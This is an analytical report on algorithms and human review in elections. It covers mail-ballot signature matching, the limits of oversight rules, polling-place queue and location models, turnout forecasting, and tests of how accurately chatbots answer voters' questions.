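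A hypothetical county receives 100,000 envelopes, 20 of them signed by someone other than the voter. The software accepts 80,000 and sends staff the other 20,000, including all 20 forgeries. If staff wrongly reject 3% of the genuine signatures they see, they will challenge about 600 real voters to catch at most 20 forgeries. As with voter flags, most of the challenges are mistakes because forgeries are so rare.

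Washington State, which votes entirely by mail, has more checks after this first comparison. If an employee doubts a signature, other county officials look at it too. The county must then try to reach the voter, who has until the county certifies the election to "cure" the ballot by confirming the signature or supplying a missing one. The notice goes out by first-class mail, according to the University of Washington (2025), so the voter once again has to open a letter and reply in time.

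The Washington State Auditor's *Evaluating Washington's Ballot Rejection Rates* (2022) examined the 2020 general election. Excluding late ballots, the statewide rejection rate was 0.72% of about 4.2 million ballots, and county rates ranged from 0.04% to 1.5%. Even after the auditors accounted for voters' age, race, education and income, some counties were four to seven times as likely as others to reject a ballot. For mismatched signatures alone, the largest gap between counties was 18-fold.

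The auditors also checked a random sample of more than 7,200 signatures. They counted a county's decision as correct if the county had accepted the signature and their software judged it genuine. Auditors trained by the State Patrol reviewed the rest, and if most of them disagreed with the county, two experienced reviewers from the secretary of state's office made the final decision. The auditors estimated that 98.7% of all the counties' decisions were appropriate.

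The 98.7% agreement rate is weak evidence about rejections, because counties accepted more than 99% of ballots and agreement on easy acceptances dominates the average. The remaining 1.3% would come to about 55,000 decisions statewide, nearly twice the number of ballots that counties rejected. The auditors also report that most of the rejected signatures in their sample were obviously different from those on file, which is better evidence that staff compared signatures competently.

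But a different signature doesn't prove that someone else signed. In the ten counties that the auditors studied most closely, voters came forward to fix 65% of challenged ballots where rejection rates were low and 50% where they were high. These challenges included unsigned envelopes. Many of the other voters may never have seen the letter telling them about the problem.

Training did not produce a common standard either. Some reviewers looked for at least three similarities, while others could not say how many they needed. Experienced state employees sometimes disagreed with each other. The audit could not measure error rates for lay or expert reviewers, because the auditors did not know who had signed each envelope. To measure error rates, an office could ask volunteers to sign their names several times and imitate each other's signatures, then test its staff on those signatures.

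Counties rejected 2.68% of ballots from voters aged 18 to 21 and 0.17% from those aged 65 or over. After accounting for other differences, the auditors estimated that the youngest voters were almost three times as likely as the oldest to have a ballot rejected. Young people may have less settled signatures and less practice at voting by mail.

The auditors estimated voters' race from surnames and places of residence. Rejection rates, including unsigned ballots, were 2.49% for Black voters, 1.57% for Hispanic voters and 0.63% for white voters. With other factors held constant, Black voters were still twice as likely as white voters to have a ballot rejected. *Understanding trends in challenged and rejected mailed ballots* reports signature mismatches separately for the general elections from 2020 to 2024. Counties rejected 0.50% of white voters' ballots for this reason, 0.79% of Black voters',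 0.94% of Asian voters' and 0.96% of Hispanic voters'.

The auditors looked for racial bias in how counties had decided the inconclusive signatures and found none. The differences may therefore begin before anyone compares signatures. If a voter's only signature on file is from a form she completed at 18, even a fair reviewer may reject the one she uses at 25. The auditors recommend collecting and keeping more signatures, which would help her more than better software or a stricter reviewer.

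### The case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight that governments require of them. He adds that such rules may also do harm by creating a false sense of security about adopting an algorithm and making vendors and policymakers less accountable for the damage it does. Brian Broderick's defence of SAVE as only a tool shows how responsibility can move from the supplier to the reviewer.

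Overestimating how many errors reviewers catch can leave voters worse off than having no reviewer. Suppose an office can buy cautious software that wrongly flags 100 voters for removal or aggressive software that wrongly flags 500. It buys the aggressive software because it expects staff to catch 90% of the errors, leaving 50 wrongful removals. If staff catch only half, there will be 250 wrongful removals, compared with 100 if the office had bought the cautious software and removed everyone it flagged.

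Some evidence supports human review. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistakes. Utah's manual review cleared thousands of voters whom automated checks had left unresolved. Michigan reversed a smaller share of its fraud findings when an investigator had been involved, though those cases may have been stronger to begin with.

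These examples are consistent with Green's objection, which applies to governments that assume human review will reduce errors without checking whether it does. The successes show that review can reduce errors if it brings in new information. The Utah employees compared several records and read the original forms, but a rule that only requires a person to approve each decision does not require those steps.

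Walter (2023) concludes that nobody should rely on human oversight where tests show it failing to prevent harm. For an election office, that would mean choosing software and thresholds as if it had no reviewers, until a test has shown how many errors they catch.

### From the laboratory to the election office

The experimental figures may not apply directly to election offices. The caseworkers spent well under a minute on a typical question and had no files to consult, while an election official may have an hour and the voter's original application. The radiologists were reading test images rather than deciding what to tell a patient, and people might take more care when a mistake would harm a real person.

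Field studies also report more resistance to algorithms than some experiments do. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. It also cites recent studies in which people frequently overrode AI recommendations. But frequent overrides don't show that people are rejecting the wrong recommendations. In research on judges described in the review, the better performers, unlike the worse ones, seemed to use further details in the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances.

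Reviewing can also be harder in a real office than in a laboratory. None of the caseworkers risked trouble for rejecting a suggestion, whereas the West Bengal officers feared blame for sparing the wrong person and had thousands of notices to sign each day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The experiments therefore support a prediction that reviewers will miss some wrong flags, including obvious ones, but not an estimate of how often this will happen in a particular county.

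### Conditions for effective review

A clerk reviewing a flag needs evidence that does not come from the flag itself. A clerk who sees only "SAVE: noncitizen" and a name can do little except agree or guess. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. Explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice. The clerk would learn more from the voter's registration form or passport record than from an explanation of why the software flagged her.

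The order in which reviewers see the evidence may matter too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people make their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. Reviewers who receive only flagged records already know the software's result, which makes their judgement less independent. An office can restore part of that independence by mixing in unflagged records and hiding the score until the reviewer has decided.

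Reviewers also need time, but extra time helps only if they have something to look up. In the study by Beck and colleagues, people who spent longer caught more errors, after adjusting for other differences, but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign the time at random, so more careful people may have chosen to work more slowly.

Authority to reject a flag is of little use if rejecting takes more work than accepting. Beck and colleagues asked half their participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those participants rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. Overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. On a voter list, though, these two changes do not cancel out if wrongly removing a voter is worse than wrongly keeping one. An election office could require equally detailed written reasons for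 accepting and rejecting a flag, and make sure that rejecting flags doesn't hurt an employee's performance figures.

Choosing and motivating reviewers is harder. In the same experiment, people with a low opinion of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth had no meaningful effect, but a bonus that small is weak evidence about pay in general. Selecting staff for their scepticism would be risky in an election office, where distrust of the software might be linked to views about who should be voting.

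Practice alone may not teach people when to distrust a system. Beck and colleagues found that it made no difference whether the first three AI figures were all correct or all wrong. The Parliament Magazine describes another experiment in which people did not learn over several rounds to disregard poor recommendations, even when told how the algorithm worked. Participants in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions were right.

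Seeded test cases can provide that feedback. The office mixes flags it already knows are right or wrong into the normal workload, without marking them, and later shows reviewers what they missed. It needs both kinds, because a reviewer who rejected every flag would score perfectly on a test containing only wrong ones. If a team catches all of 60 seeded wrong flags, the office can be about 95% confident that the team misses fewer than 5% of similar ones. With only 20 seeded wrong flags, all caught, the office can be equally confident only that the team misses fewer than 14%. The test cases must include errors that are hard to catch, such as flags on voters who gained citizenship through a parent, or the test will overstate the team's accuracy.

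The experiments by Beck, Gosciak and Gaudeul all tested people working individually, so they don't show how much a second reviewer would help. That probably depends on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. If each misses 30% of wrong flags, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. But if the second sees the first one's conclusion and repeats 80% of the first one's mistakes, both will miss 24%. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when all of them have seen the same machine suggestion. A second reviewer should therefore work from the underlying records, without knowing what the first decided.

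### What careful review costs

Reviewing 5,000 flags at 30 minutes each takes an election office 2,500 hours. Ten employees who each spend 30 hours a week on it would need a little over eight weeks. Reviewing 250 seeded cases adds 125 hours. If the first reviewers uphold 2,000 flags and a second person spends 30 minutes on each, that adds another 1,000 hours. The total is 3,625 hours, or about 12 weeks for the same ten people. To finish before the 90-day federal quiet period, they would have to start nearly six months before the election, or earlier if the office also needs to write to voters.

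The burden would be much smaller for many offices. The average Texas county in the 2025 SAVE search had about 15 flags, which one person could review in less than eight hours.

An office with too many flags for its staff can save time without rushing reviews by first using software to look for evidence that clears people, as Utah did with its licence records. A first review of 5,000 flags at 30 minutes each would take 2,500 hours. If the software clears 3,000 voters, staff can review the other 2,000 at the same pace in 1,000 hours. Reviewing all 5,000 at 12 minutes each, the pace that the USCIS whistleblower alleges, would take just as long. If no records exist that could clear people, staff can review the 2,000 flags with the best evidence and leave the other 3,000 voters registered until someone has time to review them.

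## Models and measurements of polling-place queues

Election offices also have limited staff and machines to divide among polling places on election day. A bad division can keep people from voting without removing anyone from the voter list, because some voters go home when they see a long line. Software can propose a division, but who waits depends on what officials set it to minimise and the turnout estimates they give it.

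### Load and capacity

Suppose a county has 14 voting stations for two precincts, East and West, and expects 50 voters an hour at each precinct. Voters take six minutes to fill in their ballots at East and nine at West, where they have more local questions to decide. Giving each precinct seven stations looks fair.

The load on a precinct is the number of arrivals multiplied by the time each voter occupies a station. At East, 50 voters need 300 minutes of voting time every hour, which keeps five of its seven stations busy, or 71% of its capacity. At West, 50 voters need 450 minutes, which would take 7.5 stations. West has only seven, which can serve about 47 people an hour, so the line grows by more than three people every hour. After 12 hours, 40 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait about 51 minutes.

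Moving one station from East to West gives East six and West eight, the only split that keeps both precincts below capacity. East then runs at 83% of capacity and West at 94%.

Voters at West will still wait, because people arrive in clumps and some take longer than others. A station that stands idle at 10 a.m. can't save that time for 5 p.m. With eight stations, West can serve about 53 people an hour, only three more than arrive, so a sudden group of 20 extra voters would leave a line that takes six hours to clear. With nine stations it would clear in two. A standard queue formula, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying voting times, gives these averages for West:

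| Stations at West | Capacity used | Long-run average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 107% | Keeps growing |
| 8 | 94% | 15 minutes |
| 9 | 83% | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 75% | 1 minute |

*Touchscreen Voting Machines Cause Long Lines and Disenfranchise Voters* (2008) reports the same sensitivity. In its simulated elections, small changes in voting time or in voters per machine greatly changed how many polling places had long waits. Its rule of thumb is to load machines to no more than half their capacity. By that rule, East needs 10 stations and West needs 15, so the county would have to find 11 more.

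Allen, Yang and colleagues point out in *Determining resource requirements for elections using indifference-zone generalized binary search* that queue formulas like the one behind the table cannot handle arrival rates that change during the day and tend to underestimate how many machines large polling places need. The formulas also give no figure for the longest wait. Researchers therefore usually simulate the whole day, voter by voter.

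The timing of arrivals can matter as much as the total. Spence, Cañedo and Nazzal (2024) studied 20 precincts in Fulton County, Georgia, in *Using Simulation to Address Inequality and Variability in Elections*. In nine of them, at least twice as many voters arrived in the busiest hour as in the average hour. If 100 people came to East in the first hour, its six stations would serve 60 and leave 40 in line. The last of them would wait 40 minutes, even though East has enough stations for the day as a whole.

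### What each objective gives up

Many places allocate voting machines by a fixed rule. Ohio requires one machine for every 175 registered voters, according to Allen and colleagues, and Georgia sets a guideline of one voting booth for every 250. Anyone can check whether such a rule was followed, and a partisan official would find it hard to manipulate. But it ignores differences in turnout and ballot length, so it would give East and West the same number of stations if they had equal numbers of registered voters.

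Researchers have proposed several objectives to replace these rules. In the invented county below, 900 people vote at a large precinct and 100 at a small one. Each row shows the plan that does best on one objective. All the plans use the same number of machines.

| Objective | Wait at large precinct | Wait at small precinct | Average voter's wait | Gap between precincts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average wait | 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 55 minutes |
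| Lowest longest wait | 12 minutes | 30 minutes | 13.8 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Smallest range of waits | 34 minutes | 22 minutes | 32.8 minutes | 12 minutes |

Minimising the average wait leaves 100 people waiting an hour, because they are too few to affect the average much. Minimising the longest wait halves their wait and adds seven minutes to everyone else's. Minimising the range brings the two precincts' waits closest together, but compared with minimising the longest wait, 900 people wait 22 minutes longer so that 100 can wait eight minutes less. The longest wait in the county also rises from 30 minutes to 34.

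Yang, Allen and colleagues (2013), in *The call for equity*, developed algorithms for minimising the range and applied them to voting machines in Franklin County, Ohio. This objective is attractive because it keeps any precinct from being treated much worse than another, but it also counts equally long lines as a success. Wang and Yang (2014), in *Efficiency and Equity Tradeoffs in Voting Machine Allocation Problems*, instead calculate how much efficiency a county would give up for a given gain in equality, and the reverse. Officials can then see the tradeoff and choose for themselves.

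The trade-off may be small when the existing division is poor. *Could Simulation Optimization Have Prevented 2012 Central Florida Election Lines?* (Li, Allen and Akah, 2013) simulated 479 polling places in four counties where ballots ranged from 24 to 36 items. Its method for reducing the longest wait starts with a few booths at every location, then repeatedly adds one wherever the expected wait is longest, until all 3,260 are in use. Compared with dividing the booths by number of eligible voters, this cut the longest expected delay in closing from about 6.8 hours to less than 2.5, and the average wait from 49 minutes to 39.

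Li and colleagues acknowledge that these results are tentative. They did not know how many booths each location had or how long voters took, so they estimated both. Their simulation was also a weak predictor of lateness at individual locations, where each extra minute it predicted went with only about a quarter of a minute of actual lateness.

Spence and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the average and longest times voters spent at each precinct. The average time voters spent at the polling place fell from 50 minutes to 41. At Mountain Park, a small precinct with high turnout, it fell from 2 hours 47 minutes to 11 minutes after the software increased the number of ballot-marking machines there from two to eight.

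The paper's detailed results show that the new plan deprived at least one precinct of equipment it needed, although the paper concluded otherwise. At Hoyt Smith, the average time rose from 15 minutes to 47 because the software took away one of three check-in devices. The remaining two could serve 60 people an hour, but about 62 arrived each hour. The same plan gave five check-in devices and 26 ballot-marking machines to Tracey Wyatt, where only 45 people voted all day. The software had tried at most 600 plans, a tiny fraction of those possible, so its "optimal" plan was only the best it had found. A clerk who divided each precinct's expected voters by its capacity would have spotted the mistake in minutes.

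The longest time in the system, 5.6 hours at Ormewood Park, hardly changed. Under the study's assumptions, a single scanner handles about 75 ballots an hour, allowing for stops to empty it, but about 116 voters arrived each hour. The software could move check-in devices and ballot-marking machines but could not add a scanner, so it could not have eliminated the line there. An objective is of little use if the software cannot control the cause of the delay.

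### A limit on waiting as a constraint

An office can also treat the wait as a constraint and minimise something else. The model in *Optimal Consolidation of Polling Locations* selects polling places to close so as to minimise the extra distance voters travel, while limiting how many voters wait longer than a set time, such as 30 minutes. Allen and colleagues search for the smallest number of check-in stations and machines that keeps the longest expected wait within 30 minutes. They report that their methods cut waits by more than three hours in at least one location in 2016.

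The 30-minute figure comes from a presidential commission, which concluded in 2014 that nobody should have to wait longer to vote. South Dakota law calls a longer wait unreasonable.

The wording of the limit affects which plans are acceptable. In the invented county, the plan with the lowest average wait would meet a target of "90% of voters within 30 minutes", even though everyone at the small precinct waits an hour. Applying the limit to each polling place would rule that plan out. Sometimes no plan can meet the limit with the machines available, and the office then learns before election day that it has to borrow or buy more. A model that only minimises waits would not make that shortage obvious.

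### Distance to the polling place

Choosing where to put polling places raises the same problem, with distance in place of time. Minimising the average distance can leave a few people very far away, while minimising the longest distance ignores everyone except the person who lives farthest out. Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, use a measure between the two, the Kolm–Pollak equally distributed equivalent. It is the distance that, if everyone travelled it, would be as bad as the actual unequal distances:

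K = (1/k) × ln[(e^(kz₁) + e^(kz₂) + … + e^(kz_N)) / N]

Here z₁ to z_N are the distances that N people travel, and k sets how much extra weight long distances get. If three people live next door to the polling place and one lives 400 metres away, and k is 0.0025, the four exponentials are 1, 1, 1 and about 2.72. Their average is 1.43. The natural logarithm of that is 0.357, and dividing it by k gives about 143 metres. The average distance is 100 metres, so the penalty for inequality is about 43 metres.

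| Distances of four people | Average | Longest | Kolm–Pollak, aversion 1 | Kolm–Pollak, aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50, 75, 125, 150 | 100 | 150 | 107 | 113 |
| 0, 0, 200, 200 | 100 | 200 | 124 | 143 |
| 0, 0, 0, 400 | 100 | 400 | 143 | 191 |

The measure also avoids the flaw in minimising the range, because making everyone travel farther always makes the score worse. However, someone has to choose the level of aversion to inequality, and no calculation can determine the right level, just as none can determine the right error cost ratio for removals.

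Advocacy groups used the model to propose early-voting sites in one Georgia county before the 2024 election. They allowed it to select fire stations and churches only where this improved access enough to justify the disruption. *Geographic Access to Polling* (Skipper, 2025) describes a case study of early-voting sites in DeKalb County over three elections.

Distance to the polling place affects whether people vote, though estimates vary widely. Bagwe, Margitic and Stashko (2026), in *Polling Place Location and the Costs of Voting*, used data on more than 15 million voters to compare people who lived on either side of precinct borders in 2018, who were therefore similar except for their polling place. Each extra mile reduced the chance of voting in person by 2.8 percentage points in Pennsylvania and 1.4 in Georgia. In Georgia, where anyone could vote by mail, enough people switched to mail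 that there was no clear effect on overall turnout. Overall turnout fell in Pennsylvania, which required an excuse for a mail ballot at the time.

Bagwe and colleagues also review a study of nine municipalities in Massachusetts and Minnesota that put the loss at 4 to 12 points per mile, and another that found about 1.6 points across ten states. Research in North Carolina found no effect. Bagwe and colleagues think much of the disagreement reflects real differences between places. In Pennsylvania, the quarter of people living closest to their polling place, about 0.4 miles away on average, became 7.7 points less likely to vote in person for each extra mile. The researchers found no clear effect among the quarter living farthest away. They suggest that how people travel explains much of the difference between the two groups, since an extra mile matters more on foot than by car.

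The goals of maximising turnout and equalising access conflict here. The Kolm–Pollak measure gives the most weight to people who live far from their polling place, while the turnout estimates suggest that an extra mile stops more people from voting if they live close to it. An office that wants the highest turnout might therefore move a site closer to a dense neighbourhood where few people drive, while one that wants equal access might move it towards the edge of the county. There is still a case for equal access even if distant voters turn out anyway, because they have to make the longer journey.

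Bagwe and colleagues estimate that moving Pennsylvania's polling places to the best existing buildings would raise turnout by five points. But half of the 2018 sites were already within 0.4 miles of the best location, and given the average effect of distance on turnout, a 0.4-mile move would add only about one point. The five-point estimate seems to depend heavily on how sharply turnout responds to distance among people who live near their polling place.

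### How long voters wait

Models can only predict waits, and measuring them across a country is difficult. Chen, Haggag and colleagues (*Racial Disparities in Voting Wait Times*, 2019) used smartphone location data from the 2016 presidential election. They looked for phones that came within 60 metres of a polling place on election day and recorded a position inside the building, excluding any that also spent time there in the week before or after. That left 154,489 likely voters at 43,413 polling places. Half of them spent less than about 14 minutes there, the average was 19 minutes, and 18% spent more than half an hour. These times include filling in the ballot.

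Residents of entirely Black neighbourhoods spent 29% longer at the polls than residents of entirely white ones, a difference of about five minutes. They were also 74% more likely to spend more than 30 minutes there. The gap remained in comparisons of polling places within the same county, and neither voters' arrival times nor the number of registered voters per polling place explained much of it. A rule that equalises registered voters per machine might therefore leave most of the gap in place.

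Chen and colleagues also describe a 2017 survey study by Stephen Pettigrew in which Black voters reported waiting twice as long as white voters and were three times as likely to wait more than half an hour. But observers with stopwatches at 528 polling places found no significant difference in the length of lines in majority-minority areas. That analysis controlled for the number of arrivals, and a later part also controlled for the number of poll workers per voter. If minority precincts get fewer workers, controlling for staffing hides one possible cause of longer waits.

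Long waits to vote have become less common nationally since 2020. *How We Voted in 2024* (Stewart, 2025) reports that, in a survey of 10,200 registered voters, 11% of election-day voters had waited more than 30 minutes, down from 14% in 2020. Among early in-person voters, the share fell from 21% to 15%. Pew Research Center (2024) found that urban and suburban voters were each about ten percentage points more likely than rural voters to have waited more than ten minutes.

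The survey included interviews with 200 people in each state, and 40% of voters nationally cast their ballots in person on election day. A typical state's sample would therefore include about 80 election-day voters, far too few to reveal a single overloaded precinct. Measuring lines directly can reveal one. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *The 2018 Voting Experience* describes a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that measured lines at 3,119 polling places during the 2018 midterms.

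*After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly* (Huseman, 2026) reports few major problems nationally in the 2026 midterms. But *Voters in battleground Texas county face longer waits* (Rice, 2026) describes long lines at some locations in a county where Republican officials had closed 30% of election-day polling places. Rice writes for Democracy Docket, a site founded by a Democratic election lawyer, and a few long lines don't establish that the closures caused them.

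### Forecasts that learn from old lines

Every method of dividing voting machines among polling places needs a forecast of how many people will come. Past turnout is the obvious source, but it leaves out people who wanted to vote and didn't, and a planner needs to count them too.

Suppose 600 people came to West at the last election, when it had seven stations, and 40 of them left because of the line. The records show 560 votes. A program trained on those records forecasts 560 voters, or about 47 an hour, which is as many as seven stations can serve. The office sends seven stations again, 600 people come, and 40 leave. The forecast matches the 560 votes recorded, so anyone who judges the program by its accuracy will keep using it.

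A spare station would break the cycle here, because eight are enough. But if the line had driven away more people, the forecast could be so low that one spare station would not be enough.

There is evidence that long lines reduce turnout. *Expert Report Long Lines* (2020), prepared for a lawsuit in Georgia, found turnout five percentage points lower in precincts with waits of more than 50 minutes than in those with waits under five. After accounting for voters' characteristics and where they lived, the estimated effect of living in a precinct with long lines was about 1.3 points. Part of the larger gap may reflect who lives in those precincts. The report also cites academic studies in which long lines lowered turnout at later elections. If that is right, a precinct could look less busy for years after one election with long lines.

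Li and colleagues tried to account for voters who had given up. Turnout in central Florida was lower where polls closed later, by about 2% of eligible voters for each hour, so they added that share to each location's recorded turnout before allocating booths. A precinct with 2,000 eligible voters that closed three hours late would get 120 more expected voters. The correction relies on a correlation, so it may count people who would have stayed at home anyway. Spence and colleagues used uncorrected 2022 check-ins to measure demand, so they would have underestimated it at any precinct where people had given up.

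Polling-place closures can distort the record in the same way, and population growth can make an accurate record out of date. Between 2012 and 2020, the average number of voters assigned to a Georgia polling place rose from 2,046 to 3,003, according to a news report cited by Spence and colleagues. ProPublica's *Why Do Nonwhite Georgia Voters Have to Wait in Line for Hours?* found that the shrinking number of polling places caused long lines mainly in nonwhite neighbourhoods, where registration had surged. A forecast based on older elections would miss these new voters, and using recent elections instead might miss people deterred by the lines.

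Officials can also use low turnout to justify further cuts. An opinion column in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quotes a 2015 memo in which the Georgia secretary of state's office told counties how to make the case for fewer polling places. The office advised them to calculate how many people had voted at each location on each day. Those counts are relevant because money spent on an empty polling place could shorten lines elsewhere. But the counts alone don't show whether a site is quiet because of low demand or because it is hard to reach or opens for too few hours.

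### The Election Assistance Commission's forecasting case

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's 2026 guide includes a case study on turnout forecasting. An election office asked an AI tool how to predict an event from similar past events. Staff used data from five earlier primaries to calculate the percentage of early voters who came on each day. The tool used these percentages to predict turnout on later days for which the office already had results, and an official adjusted the model to fit the actual figures. During a new primary, staff could forecast turnout from the first day's count. For example, if the first day usually supplied 8% of early voters and 1,200 people came, the forecast would be 15,000 early voters in total.

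Checking predictions against known results is much better than trusting them untested, and can expose a method that makes no sense. But once the official had adjusted the model to fit those results, their agreement was no longer independent evidence. Building the model from four primaries and predicting the fifth without further changes would have been a stronger test, though five elections are very few. The guide gives no error figures, so another office can't tell how large a margin to allow.

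The case study tested the daily share of early voters, which helps an office order ballots and schedule staff for the rest of the voting period. That share doesn't show how many people will come to a particular precinct on election day, or at what hour, and those arrivals determine waits. Errors that look small in a county total can be serious at a single precinct. If West gets 55 voters an hour instead of 50, its eight stations are over capacity and the line grows all day.

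More elaborate software also depends on its forecast. *Efficient, Fast, and Fair Voting Through Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2025) describes a system that predicts arrivals by the hour, then simulates check-in, ballot marking and scanning for every workable combination of equipment on each remaining day. If the predictions omit people who gave up last time, even an accurate simulation will calculate waits for too few voters.

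The Commission's case study also did not test for deterred voters, and no comparison with recorded turnout could have found them. An office needs to measure them separately, for example by having poll workers count the people in line every hour and note how many leave. Where a line lasted most of the day, the office should treat recorded turnout as the minimum number of people who wanted to vote, and not use it as a reason to send fewer machines next time.

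## Tests of automated election information

Many voters now ask chatbots when and where to vote and what to bring. In a recent survey, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Researchers test chatbots by asking questions a voter might ask and checking the answers against election law and official websites. The error rates they find depend heavily on which questions they choose.

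### The 2024 tests

In January 2024, more than 40 election officials and AI specialists put 26 questions to five leading models and rated the 130 answers in teams. An answer counted as inaccurate if more than half the team thought so. Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024) report in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* that 51% of the answers were inaccurate and 40% were harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with about one inaccurate answer in five.

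All five models gave wrong answers about registering to vote in Nevada. Four gave a deadline weeks before the election, although Nevada had allowed same-day registration since 2019. Someone who asked in the last week and believed the answer would have stayed home when they could still have registered and voted.

The researchers used the interfaces that companies offer to software developers, and Meta called the results "meaningless" because the public uses a different product. This is a fair objection to treating 51% as the error rate voters encountered in 2024, but it is less reassuring for an election office, because a vendor's voter-information tool may well run on the same developer interface.

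The same year, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) asked five chatbots about voting with a disability. More than a third of the answers contained false information, and a quarter could have discouraged or prevented someone from voting.

### Tests of newer models

States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search twice on routine questions, such as the date of the primary (*AI and Elections*). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies online threats to democracy, ran a harder test, described in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). It asked six models 15 questions for each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, with web search switched on. About half of the questions concerned a state's own rules or recent changes to them. Researchers wrote full correct answers beforehand, and seven analysts graded the replies against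 them after a language model had made a first pass.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI services questions taken from Google's most common search suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives the results of an October sample. The British think tank Demos tested five services on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election. *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* (Democracy Works, 2026) gives the error rate from what appears to be the same test.

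| Test | When | Questions | Wrong or outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angwin and colleagues | January 2024 | Mixed, United States | 51% |
| States United | Autumn 2025 | Routine, six states | 7–8% |
| States United | Early 2026 | Routine, three states | 0% |
| Demos | Spring 2026 | Rules and candidates, Scotland | 34% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Voting rules, ten states | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
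| Gardner | October 2026 | Voting logistics, close US races | 13.9% |

These tests used different questions and standards, so the table doesn't measure a trend precisely. But the American tests since 2024 have all found far fewer errors than the first one did, and accuracy has very probably improved.

The 0% error rate needs careful interpretation because, partway through the second round, Google began replacing its written summaries for election questions with lists of links, which contain no deadlines that could be wrong. All 79 answers that States United collected through one of its test accounts took this form, as did many from another. ChatGPT wrote full answers without factual errors, which is real progress on routine questions, but 89% of its answers about candidates for governor named only some of them.

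De la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly because their rules had recently changed, so the national error rate is probably lower than the 12% they found. They also counted an answer as inaccurate if it presented a conditional outcome as automatic. Another 16% of the English answers were correct but omitted information, such as a deadline or a required step, and the omission could cause a voter trouble.

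Accuracy also varied between chatbots. In the June test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Each question went to each model only once, so small differences between models mean little. In Gardner's October sample, Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, says that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

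According to Gardner, 5.9% of answers could make someone miss a deadline, show up on the wrong day or skip a required step, less than half the share that contained an error. In one example from Bot Mutiny's summary, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, which could cause people to miss them. Nevada's error in 2024 was a date that was too early, which could lead people to give up when they could still register.

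### Local rules and recent changes

When BBC Wales tested six chatbots before the May 2026 election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, all six explained the new voting system correctly, but several got local details wrong. According to Summer, in *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*, Copilot put a town in the wrong constituency, and Gemini's list of likely candidates included a politician who had died in 2025. Journalists and officials had explained the new system many times, whereas a constituency's list of candidates may appear on only a few web pages.

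The United States has more than 10,000 election jurisdictions, so it has far more of these local details. Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every county. The chatbots failed to give the congressional district in 48% of cases. Some of the false information came from websites that also appeared to be written with AI's help.

Recent changes in the law caused some of the worst results in the June test. Arizona voters whose mail-ballot signature doesn't match the one on file have five calendar days after election day to confirm it. Five of the six models gave the older limit of five business days. For the November 2026 election, that answer put the deadline on Tuesday the 10th instead of Sunday the 8th, so a voter who relied on it could have arrived two days late. The old limit is still in Arizona's permanent statute, which a temporary law overrides through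 2026, so a model could quote an official page and still be wrong.

Models also did worse when the important rule was not the subject of the question. Utah asks mail voters to write four digits of an identification number on the ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When asked about this directly, the models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained what happens if the voter leaves them out. An office that tests a chatbot only with direct questions will overestimate how well it serves people who don't know what to ask.

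### Answers in Spanish

In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Most of the difference came from omissions, even though the Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones. Answers to the simple question of whether one can vote by mail in a given state were complete and correct 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish.

Machine translation made some answers worse. De la Fuente and colleagues found that literal translations blurred the difference between a voting location and a county election office. Someone who follows such an answer on election day could go to an office where they can't vote. A fixed glossary of election terms, approved by a fluent speaker who knows the local procedure, would prevent this mistake.

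Gardner found that 32% of the Spanish voting questions ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. When Spanish answers cited an official source, only 15% of the citations led to a page in Spanish. Referring voters to an official website is therefore less useful for people who can't read English.

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's guide warns that AI can perform differently across languages and suggests comparing the output of several tools. Comparison may expose a mistake that only one tool makes, but it is weak protection against errors that the tools share. For example, all six models gave outdated advice in at least one language about misdated mail-ballot envelopes in Pennsylvania, where a court had ruled in 2025 that a wrong date alone cannot disqualify a ballot.

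### Chatbots run by public bodies

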